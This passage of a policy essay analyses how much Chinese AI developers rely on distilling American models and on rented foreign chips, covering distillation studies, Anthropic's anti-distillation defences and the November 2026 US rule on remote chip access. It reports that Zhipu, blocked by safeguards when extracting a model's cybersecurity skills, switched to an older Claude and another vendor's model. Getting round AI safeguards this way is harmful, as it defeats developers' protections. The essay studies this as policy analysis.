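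Training on a small amount of data can improve a model a lot. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50% after 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. A thousand examples can't have taught it much mathematics, so they probably brought out skills that Qwen already had. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to their effect, which weakens Lambert's argument that 150,000 were too few to matter.

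*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test in which OpenAI found many faulty problems, and the second scored 71.8%. The second model therefore failed 44% more often, which shows that the full reasoning is valuable. The comparison doesn't show how much distillation added in total, because that depends on what the model would have scored without it.

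A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Lambert writes that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect. The open-source OpenThoughts project trained better models on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than on outputs from R1, which is about 20 times larger. Since anyone can download QwQ, a Chinese developer that lost access to Claude would still have decent teachers for many skills.

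None of these experiments involves a model close to the size of Kimi K3 or a skill at the limit of what American models can do. Settling the question would require training K3 or the latest Qwen twice, once with Claude's outputs and once without, which only Moonshot and Alibaba could do.

The lag formula from the section on compute can still give a rough estimate of distillation's effect. Epoch AI guesses that learning from a rival's outputs shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold. If that makes the gap effectively about threefold, the expected lag falls from 11 months to 5 when methods improve threefold a year, and from 7 or 8 months to 4 when they improve tenfold. Distillation would then shorten the lag by four to six months. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, so on this estimate it would have been nearly twice as long without distillation. Lambert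 would presumably put the contribution lower. Even on Epoch AI's guess, most of what a Chinese model can do comes from its developer's own training, which is hard to reconcile with the federal agencies' word "core".

### When the student catches up

Of the advantages in the seven cases, this one most clearly ends when the follower catches up, because there is then no better model to copy. A follower also can't copy a model that the leader keeps private. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which isn't open to the general public. MiniMax needed only a day to start collecting data from a new model, but if a new training run takes around three months, a follower relying on distillation would always be at least three months behind, plus however long the leader had held the model back.

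A distilled model can occasionally outperform the model it learned from. Lambert's example is Claude Sonnet, which was ahead of the larger Opus for a time. He thinks much of that lead came from distilling unfinished versions of Opus. Good data and quick iteration made up for Sonnet's smaller size. A developer that is behind can also distill from several models, using one for coding and another for mathematics, and so keep benefiting from distillation until its model matches the best one on every skill.

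Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, began fine-tuning its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal, while doing the same with GPT or Claude would have broken their developers' terms. If Chinese developers caught up and kept releasing their weights, their American rivals would be learning from them too, and distillation would be easier for the Americans than for the Chinese developers.

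Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in an April memo that capabilities built on distillation may not last as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better defences would affect only future gains. A model that has learned to find duplicate invoices keeps that skill after Anthropic blocks its developer, and the developer can use that model to train the next one.

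### Bills, warnings and countermeasures

The US government has mostly issued warnings so far. The September advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious traffic, subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers and share what they find. Commentators at Lawfare doubted that the White House's earlier plan would do much to scare Chinese companies. By May there were also bills in Congress, an executive order and committee oversight. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objected that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps a standard training method together with the abuse of accounts, and that some of the proposed measures were aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

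The developers' own defences have had a more measurable effect. Anthropic summarizes Claude's reasoning before showing it, blocks requests that look like attempts to extract it, and can ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence suggesting that distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data. Anthropic has since extended a further protection, described in its *Preserved thinking*, to all customers who build on its newest models.

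The 90% to 99% figure can cover only what Anthropic detects, and a student model trained on the summaries still scored 71.8%. The defences also cost Anthropic money, since distillers are paying customers, and it says it has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of business. At Opus 5.5's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million and $20 million. That is a small sum for Anthropic, but a smaller developer might be less willing to lose it. One developer's defences also do little if other developers' models are easier to distil. When safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's researchers switched to an older Claude model and to a model from another American company.

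If the defences work as well as Anthropic says, Chinese developers' progress in 2027 should indicate how much they had been relying on distillation. Those that relied on it most, which would be Alibaba judging by the number of exchanges, should fall further behind on the newest skills but keep their older ones. The result will be hard to interpret, however, because the US tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips only a month later.

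## The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips: is the limit money or time?

For most of 2026, a Chinese developer could legally use Nvidia's best chips as long as the chips stayed outside China. A company in Malaysia or Indonesia would buy the chips and put them in a data centre, and the developer would rent them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Chinese developers had been willing to pay for these chips, so the rule is better evidence than most events of whether they are short of money or time.

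### Renting chips they couldn't import

For nearly twenty years, US officials had not counted the sale of cloud computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Sending advanced chips to a company headquartered in China required a licence, wherever the chips were going. But Chinese customers who rented chips from a Malaysian company never received the chips themselves. Official guidance from May 2026 allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to carry on for the time being, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

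Renting became more popular after the US cracked down on chip smuggling in late 2025. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), summarizing an article in The Information, says that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, and that this access was vital for training Kimi K3. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Alibaba also used Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, after K3's release, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

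Many restricted chips also reached China itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips. The new rule does not affect these chips, but they are very unevenly distributed. According to Liang, DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia chips in May.

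### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in other countries.

The rule limits remote access by controlling where advanced chips go, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although news reports often describe it as treating remote access itself as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

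"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s,

or a little over 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between several data centres that work as one, because the rule adds linked sites together.

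This allows a lot of useful work, but not training a large model. DeepSeek's final run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or five months on 760 chips, and K3 has four times as many parameters as V3. Serving users fits much more easily under the threshold. K3 needs the memory of at least 35 H100s, so one site could hold about 20 copies, and a developer could rent at many unconnected sites. This may explain SemiAnalysis's expectation, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese developers will train models at home and use chips abroad to serve users.

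The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Qualifying American companies are exempt. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would matter most to operators that want to buy more Nvidia chips.

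The rule may still change, since the government is taking comments until 19 January. A bill that would regulate remote access more directly has passed the House of Representatives but not yet the Senate.

### How much delay?

As of early December, the deadline for existing data centres was more than two months away, so most estimates of the rule's effect are forecasts. The best-known ones are also based on different assumptions.

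| Who | Expected effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, according to unnamed sources | Time between major releases doubles from six months to a year or longer | It loses all access to computing power abroad |
| DeepSeek researchers, in internal discussions | Gap between the best US and Chinese models grows from three to six months to nine | American developers stop distillation completely |
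| An unnamed source on Zhipu | GLM-5.5 slips from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later | The chip rule adds to delays partly caused by safeguards against distillation |

The DeepSeek estimate comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Parekh's summary shows that nine months is the whole gap, so the added lag is three to six months. The researchers were discussing distillation in October, before the government announced the chip rule. If Chinese developers lose both distillation and rented chips, the gap could well be larger than nine months.

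Moonshot's chip estimate gives the time between its releases, which isn't the same as its lag behind the American leader. If each new Moonshot model comes out three months behind the leader and releases are six months apart, Moonshot is nine months behind just before the next release and six months behind on average. If releases are twelve months apart, those figures rise to 15 and nine months. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, as long as each new model is still only three months behind when it comes out. Smaller updates like K3.1 Pro would reduce this increase.

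The lag formula from the section on compute gives a similar answer. If a developer permanently loses half its compute, its lag grows by two to three months, depending on how fast methods improve.

Larger Chinese companies expect delays too. In November, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The article attributes these delays to export controls in general, so they don't show the effect of the November rule alone.

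### Forty experiments before a release

A lab that loses chips loses time, as a hypothetical example shows. The lab has 10,000 chips and uses 2,000 to serve its customers, which leaves 8,000 for research. Before each release it runs 40 experiments, each of which takes 1,000 chips for two weeks. It can run eight at once, so the experiments take five rounds, or ten weeks. It then trains the final model on all 8,000 chips for 12 weeks and tests it for four. The whole cycle takes 26 weeks, or six months.

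Now the lab loses half its chips. Its customers still need 2,000, so research falls from 8,000 chips to 3,000. The lab can run only three experiments at once, and the final run takes almost three times as long:

| | Experiments | Final run | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 chips | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 5,000 chips | 28 weeks | 32 weeks | 4 weeks | 64 weeks |
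| 5,000 chips, 20 experiments | 14 weeks | 32 weeks | 4 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 5,000 chips, 20 experiments, half the final training | 14 weeks | 16 weeks | 4 weeks | 34 weeks |

Losing half the chips makes the cycle about two and a half times as long, because the lab takes the entire loss out of research. It could turn customers away instead, as Moonshot did in July, but it would lose revenue and the data from serving them.

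The last two rows show that the lab can recover most of the lost time by doing less. If it runs 20 experiments instead of 40, it has fewer ideas to choose from, and if it halves the final training, the model is probably weaker. A lab in this position can release a model late or a worse one sooner, and outsiders who look only at release dates will miss the loss in quality.

The example also suggests that Moonshot's forecast isn't a worst case. If the hypothetical lab lost only 40% of its chips, its cycle would take 48 weeks. If it lost 80%, it would have just enough chips for its customers and none for research. Moonshot reportedly had the vast majority of its Nvidia access abroad, so if it expects the interval between releases only to double, it must be counting on finding other chips or doing less in that time.

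### What money can still buy

Moonshot has already scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Renting a B300, a Blackwell chip, cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. At that price, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 of them for a year, more than ten times the threshold. Moonshot was evidently prepared to pay, so the immediate limit in this case was access rather than money.

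The effect across the industry may be much larger. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the same hourly price, that is enough to rent 200,000 B300s for a year, or 40,000 for five years. Asian data centres have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of a B300 had fallen by 7% since the end of October. If that was because Chinese customers were leaving, the rule is making compute slightly cheaper for their competitors, though a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

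Money still helps. A rich developer can pay more for the chips that are still available, and Parekh lists leases through intermediaries among the remaining routes. It can also order Chinese chips before its rivals do. But the same spending now saves less time than it did, which fits Liang's view that shortages of things other than money would delay DeepSeek.

### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative, a family of AI chips called Ascend. It says its Ascend 950 chips have a peak speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half that of an H100 and a fifth that of the chips in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips. If these are Ascend 950s, their combined peak speed equals that of about 8,000 H100s, a useful addition to DeepSeek's Nvidia chips. But it equals that of only 3,200 GB300s, and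 Liang thought a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000.

A chip's peak speed matters less than how much of it a developer can use, which depends on the job. To serve users, a developer loads a copy of the model onto a few dozen chips. If a chip fails, the software sends requests to another copy. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must combine their results after every step, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others. Small errors in the arithmetic can also build up over weeks. Developers have spent many years getting Nvidia's software to handle these problems, and much less time on Huawei's.

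DeepSeek seems to have run into this problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, had run into persistent technical trouble, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released ten months after that report, suggests that the problem can be solved. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese processors. If so, Chinese chips can now be used to pre-train a large and popular model. Meituan's claim doesn't establish how much longer the run took than it would have on Nvidia chips, or how many attempts failed first. Final runs are also a small part of research compute, so a company could train its released model on Chinese chips and still do most of its experiments on Nvidia's.

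Reinforcement learning may be the easiest part of training to move off Nvidia chips. Most of its compute is used to generate the model's attempts at tasks, which is much the same work as serving users. A developer could generate the attempts on Huawei's chips and keep its Nvidia chips for adjusting the parameters. This would suit Chinese developers quite well, because they say the gap is in post-training.

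But Huawei can't make nearly enough chips. Parekh estimates that Nvidia's chips deliver more than 25 times as much AI compute in 2026 as Huawei's. Even if every Chinese developer could easily train on Ascend chips, most would have to wait for them. Imports from Nvidia won't make up the difference either. The US had been willing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip, but Beijing was blocking imports, and on 17 November Nvidia said it was ending all sales to China.

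### Does scarcity make developers efficient?

Some people think the controls will eventually help Chinese developers, because these developers will keep looking for methods that need fewer chips for as long as the controls last. Parekh, for example, writes that they have a long history of turning scarcity into efficiency. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 is a good example. Zhipu released it four days after the rule took effect, while its 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 was delayed. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, but Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

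Even if that is true, the saving has to be compared with what Zhipu could have done with more chips. If the invented lab had half its chips, it would need to cut the compute for its experiments and final run by more than 60% to get back to a 26-week cycle. That would be a great achievement, but with the same methods and all 10,000 chips, the lab could release a model every 12 or 13 weeks, so the shortage would still slow it down.

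A shortage of chips could be an advantage only if it led a lab to discoveries it wouldn't otherwise have made, and if those discoveries were worth more than the chips it lost. The first condition is plausible, though OpenAI's prices in October suggest that having plenty of chips doesn't stop a company from working on cost. A shortage also makes discoveries harder, because labs find better methods by running experiments and can run fewer of them without enough chips.

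The second part is harder to believe for any single lab, because rivals can adopt a published method and still have more chips. A lab that learned to work with few chips would do well if the US later lifted its controls, since it would then add the chips to the skill it already had.

The argument is stronger for China's chip makers. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and to strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own. Chinese developers that preferred Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei and its domestic competitors, and their engineers will find and fix faults in the software. If that eventually gives China a large supply of cheap chips, its AI developers would have an advantage that didn't depend on being behind. Their progress would be slower in the meantime,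 perhaps for two years or more, since Liang expected limited chip production to hold Chinese developers back through 2028.
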